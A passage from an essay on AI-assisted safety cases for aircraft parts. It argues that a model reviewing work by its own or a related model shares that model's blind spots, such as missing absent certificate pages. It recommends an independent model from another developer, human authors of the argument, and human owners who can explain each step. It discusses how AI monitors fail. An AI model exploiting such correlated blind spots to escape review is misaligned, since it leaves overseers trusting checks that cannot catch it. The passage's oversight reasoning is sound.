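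The conflict of interest is greatest when the agent's own model, or another from the same family, writes or reviews the safety case. Related models tend to make the same mistakes. If the parts agent's model fails to detect missing pages in certificates, it may also omit that hazard from the hazard list, then miss the omission when it reviews the list. The certificate check, the hazard list and the review would all agree, much as AOG's forged certificates agreed with its forged memos. If the model's developer also supplies the tool that writes the case, the developer has a commercial interest in the case succeeding.

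The company should therefore use a model from a different developer to look for objections, and have its own engineers and clerks write the argument. A false objection wastes an hour, which is less serious than a false reassurance that could put an unfit part in an engine. Someone would still have to read all 171 objections in a set like Rohlinger's, so the company should start with those about engine parts. If AI drafts any of the text, the owner of the case should be able to explain each step to the reviewer without asking the model.
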